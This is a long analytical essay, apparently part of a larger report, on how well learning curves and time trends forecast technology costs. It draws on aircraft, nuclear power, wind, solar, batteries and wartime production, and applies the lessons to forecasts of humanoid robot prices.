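On the standard learning curve, unit cost never rises. The main counterexample is the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner that Lockheed began delivering in 1972. *Learning and Forgetting*, a 2000 paper by the economist Lanier Benkard, analysed Lockheed's records of the labour hours for individual aircraft. Hours fell steeply at first but rose after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, even though cumulative output was still growing.

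Benkard explained the rise by organisational forgetting, the loss of production knowledge over time. In place of cumulative output, his model uses a stock of experience that shrinks as well as grows:

E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t)

Here E is the stock of experience, q is the number of aircraft built in the period, and δ is the share of experience that survives from one period to the next. Benkard estimated that about 61% of Lockheed's experience survived each year. He also found that experience with the original L-1011 carried over only partly to the L-1011-500, a shorter version with a longer range.

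As a simplified example, suppose a manufacturer with a learning rate of 20% builds 40 aircraft a year for four years and then 8 a year for three years. Over those last three years, cumulative output rises from 160 to 184, so the standard curve forecasts a 4% fall in hours per aircraft. In the model with forgetting, the stock of experience falls from 88 to 36 and hours per aircraft rise by about 34%. If the model with forgetting is correct, the standard forecast for the final year would be nearly 30% too low.

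The slump in production was part of a commercial failure. Benkard (2004), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft*, estimates that Lockheed sold the plane for less than its variable cost during essentially all 14 years of production. It lost about $2.5 billion that way, on top of $2.5 billion in development costs. Benkard's model suggests the gamble was reasonable, because Lockheed always had some chance of future success and each sale moved it along the learning curve.

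Prices for the L-1011 stayed fairly flat while its costs changed a lot, so a learning curve fitted to its prices would have been a poor guide to costs. Robot makers may also sell at a loss to gain experience, and an early price would then be too low a starting point for a cost forecast.

Other economists dispute that Lockheed forgot anything. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, describes a study of the MD-80, a smaller airliner made by McDonnell Douglas. The study's model accounts for strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, whose owners may demand spare parts that the manufacturer must take from unfinished planes. It closely tracks the MD-80's costs, including a period when costs rose as the company increased output to meet new orders. The economists conclude that the data do not support forgetting as the cause. They had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages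 and used a substitute when they applied the model to the L-1011, so the study is a weaker test of Benkard's own case.

Estimates of forgetting at the Liberty shipyards have also shrunk. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used better records and found rates that were far below earlier estimates and "may well be zero". Benkard's 39% is therefore contested, and it comes from only one aircraft. The rise in Lockheed's labour hours is much less open to dispute.

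The two explanations differ in when they would most affect costs in a fast-growing industry. If experience decays, the main effect would come after growth stops. If output doubled every year and 39% of experience disappeared annually, costs would be about 11% above the standard curve but would fall at the same rate. In the earlier example of a jump to 10 million robots a year, the cost on the standard curve falls to $10,700 after about nine more years. With forgetting, the stock of experience would level off at about 26 million robots and the cost at about $16,800. Parts shortages would raise costs earlier, during the expansion.

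### The F-35

The F-35 shows that costs can fall slowly with experience even in a large, continuing programme. Its air force version, the F-35A, has an estimated learning rate of about 9%, compared with about 14% for two earlier fighters, the F/A-18E/F and the F-22. These estimates use flyaway cost, which is the cost of a finished aircraft excluding development. Over ten doublings of cumulative production, a 9% rate would reduce the cost of a $100,000 robot to $38,900, and a 14% rate to $22,100.

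One likely reason is that the Pentagon began buying F-35s years before it had finished testing them. This spread out the development cost, but test results kept leading to design changes on aircraft already in production. Wright had assumed that the design would stay fixed.

The nominal price has also stopped falling. The Pentagon and Lockheed Martin agreed on $77.9 million for each F-35A in the fourteenth production lot in 2019, and on an average of $82.5 million for the next three lots in 2022. General inflation over those years was higher than that 6% increase, so the real price may have fallen slightly. In July 2023 the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets because a hardware and software upgrade was not ready, and it resumed a year later. Lockheed Martin kept building them in the meantime, which added to cumulative output but not to the number of jets in service.

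### Who learns, and what resets the curve

Workers get faster with practice, but they account for only part of the decline. Colasuonno prefers the term "progress curve" because managers, engineers and suppliers also contribute and no one can say exactly how much is due to workers. Johnstone quotes a 1960s publication by Northrop, an aircraft manufacturer, that defines the learning rate by how quickly management identifies and solves problems. The easiest problems usually get solved first, which would explain why learning slows.

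Some of this knowledge survives staff turnover because it is built into tools and drawings, but an assembly crew's skill leaves with its members. Expansion can also lower average skill. G. W. Carr, an early critic of the straight-line curve, pointed out that a factory raising its output adds new crews, each starting at its own first unit while the original crew may be on its fifteenth.

A design change restarts the learning curve for the work it affects. Suppose a firm has built 1,000 units at a 20% learning rate and then redesigns a part that accounted for a tenth of the original labour. If none of its experience carries over to the new part, the next unit takes about 80% more hours than it would have without the change. After another 100 units, the gap is about 12%. Johnstone describes the same pattern of a sharp increase and a gradual return towards the old curve after major engineering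 changes, production gaps and transfers of work between sites.

Most redesigns carry over some experience. The Stanford Research Institute tried to measure it by adding a constant to the learning curve, representing the experience a firm already had when it began, expressed in units produced. The institute later stopped using the formula because it found the constant too difficult to estimate for current programmes. Humanoid makers have the same problem, since they may inherit an unknown amount of experience from electric cars or earlier robots.

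Robots may also learn in a way that aircraft did not. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (Tong and Manea, 2026) models machines whose productivity improves with data from units already in use. Staff turnover would not erase such data, and a company could give every robot the improved software at once. But the model assumes that more data raises productivity, without measuring by how much. The gain would also be more useful work per hour, which a learning curve for manufacturing cost would not measure.

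### Planning a stable run

Learning curves have a better record when manufacturers use them to plan continued production of the same item. Billon found that a learning curve closely fitted 50 of the 54 products he studied. The three firms that made them had not used learning curves in their planning, so managers could not have been working towards the curve as a target.

He then tried to forecast labour hours from early production. In 22 of 28 cases, data from three production lots were enough to estimate the learning rate fairly accurately. His estimates were within 7% of the actual figure for nearly three quarters of the products, and within 13% for about nine in ten. For four products, the error was between 20% and 25%.

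Those good results explain why the US Air Force used the curves to negotiate prices and check whether contractors' schedules were feasible. Despite his warnings, Johnstone accepts that an estimator may apply the historical learning rate to the next lot if production has reached its full rate and the design and processes are mature.

Billon was much less confident about forecasts made before production begins. Learning rates differed by more than 6 percentage points even among models of the same basic product from a single firm, so past models were a poor guide to the next one. After ten doublings of cumulative output, the forecast cost at a 14% learning rate is about twice that at a 20% rate.

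Errors in the learning rate also compound with each doubling of cumulative output. Asher's 25% error came from extending a curve from the 100th aircraft to the 1,000th, which is 3.3 doublings. If a forecast is 25% too low at that point because its learning rate is too high, it will be too low by a factor of about 2.4 after Todd's ten doublings.

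## How well learning curves predict prices across many technologies

Testing learning curves beyond the aircraft industry requires records from many unrelated products. Researchers linked to the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Oxford have assembled a database covering goods from beer to transistors. They have run three large hindcast studies on versions of it.

The records mix unit costs and prices because Lafond and colleagues preferred unit costs but often had only prices. A learning curve fitted to prices also picks up changes in the maker's margin. Suppose a price falls from $100 to $40 over three doublings of cumulative output, while the maker's cost falls from $50 to $36. The learning rate is 26% from prices and 10% from costs. A forecast that extends the 26% rate will be too low once the margin can shrink no further.

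### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared six rules on 62 technologies, each with at least ten unbroken years of data. Two were Wright's learning curve and Goddard's rule, which ties cost to annual output. The third, often called Moore's law, was a time trend in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output. The other three were a learning curve with a one-year delay, one combining the learning curve with annual output, and one combining it with time.

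They ran hindcasts with each rule, for every technology and every possible starting year. The learning curve forecast best, with the time trend close behind. Goddard's rule did worse over short horizons, which suggests that cumulative output holds some information that annual output lacks. The rule combining learning and time fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they dropped it from the comparison. They saw this as a sign of overfitting, in which a rule with too many adjustable constants fits random variation in past data.

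The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting rules. People forecasting robot prices therefore have little to gain from choosing the best rule, and much more to gain from knowing whether those prices will behave like the prices of computer chips or of aluminium.

Their forecast for solar power shows how quickly errors grow. Using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the size of a typical error, which is a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21, so actual costs could fall outside them.

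### Why errors grow, and why short records make them worse

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the size of such errors. They started with 66 technologies, dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically reliable fall, and tested the time trend on the other 53. Their model is

log C(t) = log C(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where C(t) is the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. The next year starts from wherever the last shock left the cost, so a bad year does lasting damage. Nagy and colleagues had instead drawn a line through all the past data and treated bad years as temporary departures from it. Farmer and Lafond's version forecasts better, especially over short horizons.

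To forecast τ years ahead, they average the last m yearly changes and extend that average from the latest cost. Errors come from two places:

- Future shocks pile up. Each adds K² to the variance of the forecast, so τ years add τK².
- The estimated trend is slightly wrong. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ, which adds τ²K²/m to the variance.

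Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two parts add up:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The second part becomes larger than the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the historical record. Lafond and colleagues show that the same formula holds for the learning curve if cumulative output grows at a steady rate.

For a technology with K = 0.10, which is typical when cost falls about 10% a year, a ten-year forecast based on three yearly changes has a bracket of 10 + 100/3 = 43.3 and a standard deviation of 0.10 × √43.3 = 0.66. Because the model uses natural logarithms, the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.9. With 30 yearly changes, the bracket is 13.3 and the forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.4.

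| Yearly changes on record | Typical miss after ten years | 95% range, if K is known | 95% range, if K comes from the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | factor of 1.9 | factor of 3.6 either way | factor of 17 either way |
| 30 | factor of 1.4 | factor of 2.0 either way | factor of 2.1 either way |

The last column is the realistic one because a forecaster has to estimate the noise as well as the trend, and three yearly changes are too few to estimate noise well. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the average squared error relative to the estimated noise multiplies the bracket by (m−1)/(m−3), which has no finite value at m = 3. A ten-year forecast of $10,000 from three yearly changes would have a 95% range of about $590 to $170,000.

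Even these figures are somewhat too small, because bad years tend to follow bad years. Farmer and Lafond had to allow for a good deal of this persistence to match the errors in their hindcasts. Allowing for it raises the typical miss in the example from 1.9 to 2.3 with the short record, and from 1.4 to 1.6 with the long one.

They checked the formula against more than 6,000 forecasts, each based on only five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts. For a technology with K = 0.10, the version with persistence gives a typical error of about 11% after one year, 50% after five, a factor of 2 after ten and a factor of 3.7 after twenty.

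Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the history used from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as they would if each technology had a stable trend. The measured errors include cases where the trend broke. Over horizons longer than 11 years, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast, though few technologies have records long enough to test this.

Learning curves can become steeper as well as flatter. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the curve for launch costs steepened around 2010. Its central forecast is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, or about 17% a year, if payload keeps growing at 13.3% a year. At a learning rate of 20%, that growth would cut costs by only about 4% a year. Most of the forecast fall presumably comes from the steeper slope since 2010, so it depends on a trend that is about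 15 years old.

Fast progress also makes forecasts less certain. Across the 53 technologies, K rises almost in step with the rate of improvement:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost)

If humanoid output doubles every six months, as in Denain and Rivière, Todd's ten doublings would take five years. At his 20% learning rate, cost would fall 36% a year, and the fitted line gives a K of about 0.36. If the humanoid industry had three yearly price changes on record, the formula would give a typical forecast error of a factor of 3.7. Todd's forecast is $10,700, so the actual figure would have a two-thirds chance of being between about $2,900 and $40,000. That range doesn't allow for persistence or for uncertainty about K.

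### Output or the calendar

It seems odd that a rule based on the calendar forecasts almost as well as one based on output. The explanation, which the engineer Devendra Sahal gave in 1979, takes two lines of algebra. Suppose cost falls at a steady rate μ and cumulative output X grows at a steady rate r. Then

C ∝ e^(−μt) and X ∝ e^(rt), so C ∝ X^(−μ/r)

If a product's price falls at a constant exponential rate μ and its cumulative output grows at a constant exponential rate r, its price will follow a perfect learning curve with exponent μ/r, whatever is making it cheaper. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, for example, the price of solar panels fell about 12% a year and cumulative output grew about 32% a year, both as continuous rates. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an exponent of 0.38, or a learning rate of 23%. The learning curve and the time trend forecast yearly price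 falls that differed only in the fourth decimal place.

Annual output fluctuates, but cumulative output grows much more smoothly because each year adds only a small part of the total. Lafond and colleagues found that the yearly growth of benzene production varied by about 11 percentage points, while the growth of cumulative output varied by about one. They compared the learning curve with a rule that prices fall at a constant yearly rate, and found that the learning curve did only slightly better across 51 products.

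The rules part company when output changes pace, which is what a robot boom would mean. If past growth was steady, the error formula for the learning curve becomes

K² × (τ + (τ²/m) × (future growth ÷ past growth)²)

If a forecaster has a 30-year record and assumes that cumulative output will now grow four times as fast as before, the record is equivalent to only about two years of data at the new pace (30 divided by 4 squared). A long record from industrial robots would therefore be much less useful for forecasting a sudden surge in output.

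Forecasters must also choose whose output to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) studies electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. It finds that, even with the same learning rate, forecasts differ materially depending on assumptions about how experience spreads between designs, regions and components. If a humanoid maker that has built 100 robots learns only from its own work, ten doublings bring its total to about 100,000, but if all makers learn together and have built 21,000 robots so far, ten doublings bring the total to about 21 million.

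Sahal's algebra also produces some implausibly high learning rates. Lafond and colleagues' exponent for isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent, implies a learning rate of 69%. The solvent's cost fell 3.9% a year while its cumulative output grew 2.3% a year. At that growth rate, the nine-year record covers less than a third of a doubling. The exponents for all 51 of their products imply a median learning rate of 34%, well above Todd's 20%, but many of those products are also chemicals whose output grew slowly.

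The seven products whose cumulative output grew more than 30% a year are a better guide to robots. Their learning rates are 47% for hard disks, 44% for transistors, 38% for DRAM memory chips, 23% for solar panels, 17% for both laser diodes and polypropylene, and 5% for wind turbines. The median, 23%, supports Todd's 20% as a central guess. The spread is slightly wider than his range of 5–40%, and the three highest rates are all for computer hardware.

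### Does making more make things cheaper?

A forecaster can extend an existing trend without knowing why cost falls, but Todd's argument depends on growth in output causing the fall. He expects rapid growth in output to bring the price down sooner than it would otherwise fall.

A learning curve can appear without any learning. Suppose a product becomes 10% cheaper each year because of better materials developed elsewhere, and buyers purchase 3% more for every 1% fall in price. Output then grows 30% a year, the fitted exponent is 10/30, and an analyst will report a learning rate of 21%, even though building units faster would not have lowered the price.

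Adding a time trend to the equation should separate the effect of cumulative output from that of time, but cumulative output usually grows so smoothly that the two are hard to tell apart. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) argue in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that military production in the Second World War avoids much of this problem. The United States placed orders to meet battlefield needs rather than because prices fell. Output also rose steeply and then fell, so it did not follow a steady time trend.

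Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and dropped sharply by the following spring. Labour hours per car kept falling anyway, which suggests that accumulated experience mattered more than the rate of output. Lockheed's L-1011, by contrast, did not become easier to build as its production shrank.

The three economists collected three sets of wartime records: 152 monthly series of labour hours for ships, aircraft and vehicles; the unit costs of more than 500 military products at two dates each; and price indices for War Department contracts. The table shows the exponents they estimated, converted to learning rates.

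| Wartime record | Learning rate from output alone | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time mattered about equally in lowering costs, and the journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. The number of robots built would affect their cost, but a forecaster who attributes the whole historical fall in costs to production will overestimate how much a sudden boom can lower them.

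Suppose a robot costs $100,000, its price has been falling 20% a year while output doubled every year, and half of that fall came from the passage of time. If output then doubled ten times in five years, Todd's method would predict a price of about $10,700, because it applies the full 20% fall to each doubling. Applying half the fall to each doubling and half to each year gives about $18,800.

The wartime evidence has weak points. The 7% in the last row is not statistically significant, so it could be chance. When the economists allowed each category of contract its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original figure. They also had no monthly data on research spending. A shared time trend includes anything that improved all the factories at once, including lessons one maker learned from another, so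 some of the effect attributed to time may be learning.

Most wartime factories hardly changed their designs, whereas humanoid designs change with every generation. Differences between products were also large. The economists advise checking whether a product's own record links output to cost before subsidising it, and humanoids have almost no such record.

### Solar, batteries and the experts

Despite these doubts, learning curves and time trends have done better than the main alternative, expert opinion. Forecasters usually collect it through expert elicitation, asking specialists for a best guess and a range. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked both kinds of forecast for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts'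 did.

The models' central forecasts were also closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, by the research centre CMCC, where one of the researchers works. The researchers warn against generalising because they had few technologies to compare, the longest forecast covered ten years, and some of the experts' ranges did include the actual cost.

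Both kinds of forecast were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the central forecast was higher than the actual cost in 2019. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic. The six forecasts may provide little more evidence against that result than one or two would, because they all concern energy and end in the same year. One common cause, such as the worldwide expansion of support for clean energy, could have pushed them all off in the same direction.

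Experts have also been slow to adjust. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected future costs to be about half what a 2015 survey had predicted. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that US forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

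Batteries are the clearest success. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. Past prices follow a learning curve with a 28% rate almost perfectly. A close fit to the past is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, but an analyst who had extended the curve would at least have expected prices to keep falling.

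The same work forecasts a price of $27 in 2050 by combining the learning curve with the growth of production, which has been about 60% a year. The result depends heavily on the production forecast. The price falls from $100 to $27 after only about four doublings of production, which would take six years at 60% growth. If production grew 60% a year until 2050, it would double almost 18 times and the learning curve would give a price of about 30 cents, far less than the materials cost. The $27 forecast must therefore assume that growth slows sharply, and the learning curve can't be used to predict when.

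Solar power has the longest run of successful forecasts, but their ranges are wide. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Starting from the 2013 price, Farmer and Lafond forecast that the price would keep falling about 10% a year, with a 5% chance that it would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. For 2026, their formula gives a central forecast of about 22 cents and a 95% range of 4 cents to $1.20. Prices have stayed well inside that range, but few plausible prices would have fallen outside it.

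Way and colleagues (2022) applied such methods to the whole energy system, forecasting cost ranges under three scenarios. They concluded that a rapid switch to green energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. The size of the saving depends on whether deployment causes costs to fall or is only correlated with falling costs. If solar panels and batteries became cheaper only with time, building them sooner would mean buying more of them at high prices.

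In October 2025, *Clean technology cost projections* reported that many official and academic projections used in energy models remained too pessimistic, above all for solar power and batteries. Up to 2026, the simple rules thus predicted energy technology costs better than the experts did, and when the rules were wrong, they mostly predicted too little progress.

None of this helps directly with a machine that has no price history. One proposal, described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), is to have specialists rate how complex a technology's components are and how much makers must customise them for each buyer. Researchers then look up the range of learning rates that technologies with similar ratings have had. The premise is that specialists can rate these traits more reliably than they can estimate a learning rate directly.

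The method's developers tested it on solar panels, onshore wind and mirror-based solar plants, and the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. They ran the test after those costs were known, and three energy technologies are a small sample. Still, the method could be tried on robots now. A humanoid would score high on complexity and, if makers sell one standard model, low on customisation, so the two ratings would have opposite effects on the projection.

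### The technologies that are missing

Every result from the database depends on which products it includes. Its compilers collected published learning curves, and people tend to publish curves for products that became cheaper. Nagy and colleagues also required ten years of production data, which excludes products that failed early. Many of the chemicals come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Lafond and colleagues describe the famous 20% learning rates of the early aircraft studies as "almost surely symptoms of a sample bias".

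Farmer and Lafond also selected technologies using information that a real forecaster would not have had. They used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, then ran hindcasts from early points in that record. The 13 technologies they dropped included nuclear electricity, whose cost rose over time, one of several cases in which building more did not make hardware cheaper.

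Selecting technologies whose costs fell may not bias the error formula much, because the formula does not assume that cost falls, and a product with a flat trend can be easy to forecast. Nagy and colleagues found refined cane sugar, which Farmer and Lafond later dropped, among the easiest of their 62 technologies to predict. Farmer and Lafond also got similar results when they removed various parts of their data. Selection would distort the formula mainly if the missing technologies had more erratic costs than the included ones, which is possible but hard to check.

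The reply is less convincing for the learning rate. The wartime list of more than 500 products is the closest to an unselected sample, because the army needed all of them whether or not they got cheaper. Their unit costs give a learning rate of about 7%, compared with a median of 34% in the database. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the wartime records span only a few years and the slow-growing chemicals inflate the database's median. But the gap is large and is in the direction that selection would produce.

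Todd asks what robots would cost if makers built enormous numbers of them, so it does little harm that the database contains only products that reached mass production. But mass production does not guarantee a 20% learning rate. At the wartime learning rate for unit costs, his ten doublings would bring a $100,000 robot down to about $51,000.

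## Why some hardware stays expensive as more is built

Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies whose costs did not fall, including nuclear electricity, from their analysis. Such cases show what can stop a learning curve, and therefore what to look for in robots.

### Nuclear power in France and the United States

France built 58 pressurised-water reactors between 1971 and 1999, in conditions that should have suited a learning curve. One state utility, EDF, ordered them in large batches and kept to a few standard designs. Even so, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) found that the cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from about 4,200 francs in the mid-1970s to about 14,500 francs for the last four reactors, in 1998 money. The cost rose almost 3.5-fold over about six doublings of capacity, or roughly 22% per doubling.

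Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he divided EDF's construction spending for each year among the reactors then being built, using assumed spending patterns. Estimated costs rose in all 24 versions of these assumptions, by a factor of 3 to 4.2.

Average construction time also doubled, from 63 months for the first six reactors to 126 for the last four. Interest explains little of the rise in cost. With even spending and 5% interest, financing would add 14% to the cost of a reactor that takes 63 months and 32% to one that takes 126, so the longer construction time would raise the total cost by about 15%.

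Grubler mainly blames design changes. EDF moved from 900 MW reactors to 1,300 MW and then 1,500 MW, expecting larger units to be cheaper per kilowatt. French firms also replaced parts of the proven American design with their own. The programme ended with a new French model, the N4, and EDF built only four of them.

US nuclear plants became more expensive as more were built. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimated a learning rate of −115% from 107 US plants, meaning that cost per kilowatt multiplied by 2.15 with each doubling of cumulative capacity. One industry guideline assumes a 6% fall per doubling. Over three doublings, cost would fall 17% under the guideline but rise tenfold at the US rate. Costs rose within all four standard reactor designs that Eash-Gates and colleagues examined separately, and in three of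 them the first plant was the cheapest.

By Sahal's algebra, anything that raises costs while capacity grows will produce a negative learning rate, so a negative rate doesn't prove that building reactors made them more expensive. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, costs rose 190% across the 48 reactors that utilities began between 1967 and 1978 and finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The accident, which many people blame for rising reactor costs, led to stricter regulation and raised costs further.

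Eash-Gates and colleagues traced 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, although the reactor model they studied stayed the same. For the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around a reactor, they attributed about 30% of the cost increase to redesign and about 70% to what happened on site, including about 30% to direct interference from safety procedures. In interviews, workers said they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mostly because of missing materials and tools, overcrowding and clashes between crews.

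Moving work into factories did not solve the problem. Two recent US projects used prefabricated steel and concrete modules, but workers still had to weld them and fit their pipes and cables on site. Crews on these projects installed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed.

Other researchers think France and the United States give too bleak a picture of nuclear costs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found "no inherent cost escalation trend" in the technology. South Korea's costs fell continuously. The Breakthrough Institute, the research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, notes in its summary of the paper that a single South Korean company designs, builds and operates the country's reactors.

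Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the reactor costs in the original paper exclude interest, which adds more to the cost of slow projects. They also say that the French figures, from the national audit office, leave out €10 billion of engineering, labour and other charges. Including these charges and interest would raise the French total from €73 billion to €106 billion. South Korea is the only country in the data where costs have fallen since the 1970s, and its figures come from the utility, with no independent audit.

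Leaving out €10 billion would distort the French trend only if the missing costs fell mostly on later reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, which uses the audit office's data, concludes that earlier studies overestimated the French increase. It also finds that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* finds only modest increases within the French 900 MW series and larger ones when the design changed. The French record suggests that one buyer can learn by repeating one design. The American record shows that repeating the reactor is not enough if the rest of the plant, the crew and the rules differ from site to site.

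### Wind turbines and electrolysers

Factory-made hardware can also become more expensive during rapid growth. Bolinger and Wiser (2011), in *Understanding Trends in Wind Turbine Prices Over the Past Decade*, collected prices from 81 US turbine orders. Average prices doubled between 2002 and 2008, from about $750 to $1,500 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while world wind capacity quadrupled.

Between 1982 and 2004, the installed cost of US wind projects fell 14.4% with each doubling of capacity. A forecaster who extended that rate over the next two doublings would have expected a further 27% fall by 2008. The cost instead rose by more than 50%, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of two.

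Bolinger and Wiser estimated how much seven factors contributed, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt:

| Factor | 2002–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger turbines | +184 | +50 |
| Exchange rates | +136 | −15 |
| Labour | +91 | +12 |
| Materials, mostly steel | +71 | −31 |
| Manufacturers' profit margins | +59 | −78 |
| Warranties | +42 | −20 |
| Energy | +12 | −7 |
| Total explained | +595 | −89 |
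| Actual price change | about +750 | about −195 |

Larger turbines were the biggest factor in the increase in turbine prices but account for only a quarter of it, so most of the increase would probably have happened without them. Exchange rates and steel prices don't depend on manufacturers' experience in making turbines, and a robot maker that imports motors would face the same risks.

Prices later fell. *Land-Based Wind Energy Technology Data Update* (Wiser, Millstein and colleagues, 2025) puts the average US turbine price at $1,070 per kilowatt in 2024, or roughly $760 in 2010 dollars. That is almost exactly the 2002 price, although world capacity had grown from about 30 GW to 1,136 GW, more than five doublings. The learning rate is therefore about zero measured from 2002 but about 19% measured from the 2008 peak, so a forecast depends heavily on the starting year chosen. More recently,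 *US wind energy monitor Q4 2025* (Wood Mackenzie and American Clean Power Association, 2025) reports that tariffs were keeping US turbine costs high.

However, the price per kilowatt understates the progress because larger rotors collect more energy. *Understanding wind turbine price trends in the U.S. over the past decade*, the journal version of Bolinger and Wiser's study, concludes that the extra energy more than justified the cost of larger turbines. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2026) reports that new onshore wind farms produced electricity at an average cost of $33 per megawatt-hour in 2025, the lowest of any new source.

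Electrolysers are at an earlier stage. The energy research firm BloombergNEF titled its 2024 price survey *Rising Costs, Glitchy Tech*. *The structure of technological learning* reports that developers had announced 520 GW of projects by 2024 but had made final investment decisions on only 20 GW. Manufacturers can't cut costs through production experience if customers don't place orders. Most of a project's capital cost also goes on supporting equipment, engineering and construction, rather than on the stacks, the factory-made units that split the water.

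### What keeps costs up

Four mechanisms account for much of this record. Each can make a cost forecast from a simple learning curve too low, even if the learning rate is right. The examples below use invented figures.

Customised designs divide a maker's experience, so costs fall less. If a maker with a 20% learning rate builds 1,024 machines to one design, output doubles ten times after the first machine, and the last costs 11% as much as the first. If 64 customers each want their own design, the maker builds only 16 of each. If no knowledge carries over between designs, the last machine of each costs 41% as much as the first, nearly four times the cost under a single design. EDF built only four N4 reactors, enough for two doublings.

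Materials and bought components can set a price floor. Suppose a $50,000 machine contains $8,000 of metal, magnets and standard parts whose prices do not fall, while the remaining cost falls 20% with each doubling. After n doublings the cost is

$8,000 + $42,000 × 0.8^n

which gives $12,500 after ten doublings. A forecaster who applied 20% to the whole machine would expect $5,400, less than the floor itself. The floor can also rise, as it did when steel became more expensive for turbine makers.

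Makers may also spend their savings on better performance. If experience cuts the cost of a $50,000 machine by 20% per doubling but the maker puts half of each saving into stronger motors or better sensors, the price falls only 10% per doubling. After ten doublings it is $17,400 instead of $5,400. Buyers may be better off, as they were with larger wind turbines, but the machine costs about three times the forecast. Some of the spending on nuclear plants went toward safety. A newer American design that can cool itself without an operator needed a steel containment shell five times as thick.

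The last mechanism is the flattening described earlier for aircraft, where some parts of the cost fall faster than others. Suppose $30,000 of a $50,000 machine falls in cost by 25% per doubling and the other $20,000 by 5%. For any one doubling, the overall learning rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by each part's current share of the cost. At the start it is

0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 5% = 17%

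The rate then declines as follows:

| Doublings | Fast-learning part | Slow-learning part | Total | Learning rate over the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | 17.0% |
| 2 | $16,900 | $18,100 | $34,900 | 14.7% |
| 4 | $9,500 | $16,300 | $25,800 | 12.4% |
| 6 | $5,300 | $14,700 | $20,000 | 10.3% |
| 8 | $3,000 | $13,300 | $16,300 | 8.7% |
| 10 | $1,700 | $12,000 | $13,700 | 7.5% |

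Extending the initial 17% learning rate over ten doublings of production gives a cost of $7,800, a little over half the true figure of $13,700. A forecaster would not see the mistake in early data, because the overall rate is still about 16% over the first two doublings, so they need separate cost records for the parts.

### Complexity and customisation

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, offer a way to predict which technologies will have low learning rates. They reviewed published learning rates for low-carbon technologies and sorted the technologies by design complexity and need for customisation. The geothermal forecasting method described earlier uses similar ratings.

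In *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, an interview with Roberts, Schmidt explains that a technology's complexity depends on how its parts interact as well as how many there are. A phone has many parts, but its owner can fit a larger battery of the same voltage without changing anything else. Longer blades on a wind turbine put more load on the rest of the machine, so engineers have to redesign other parts. Malhotra and Schmidt call solar panels simple, cars and wind turbines "design-intensive", and nuclear plants complex.

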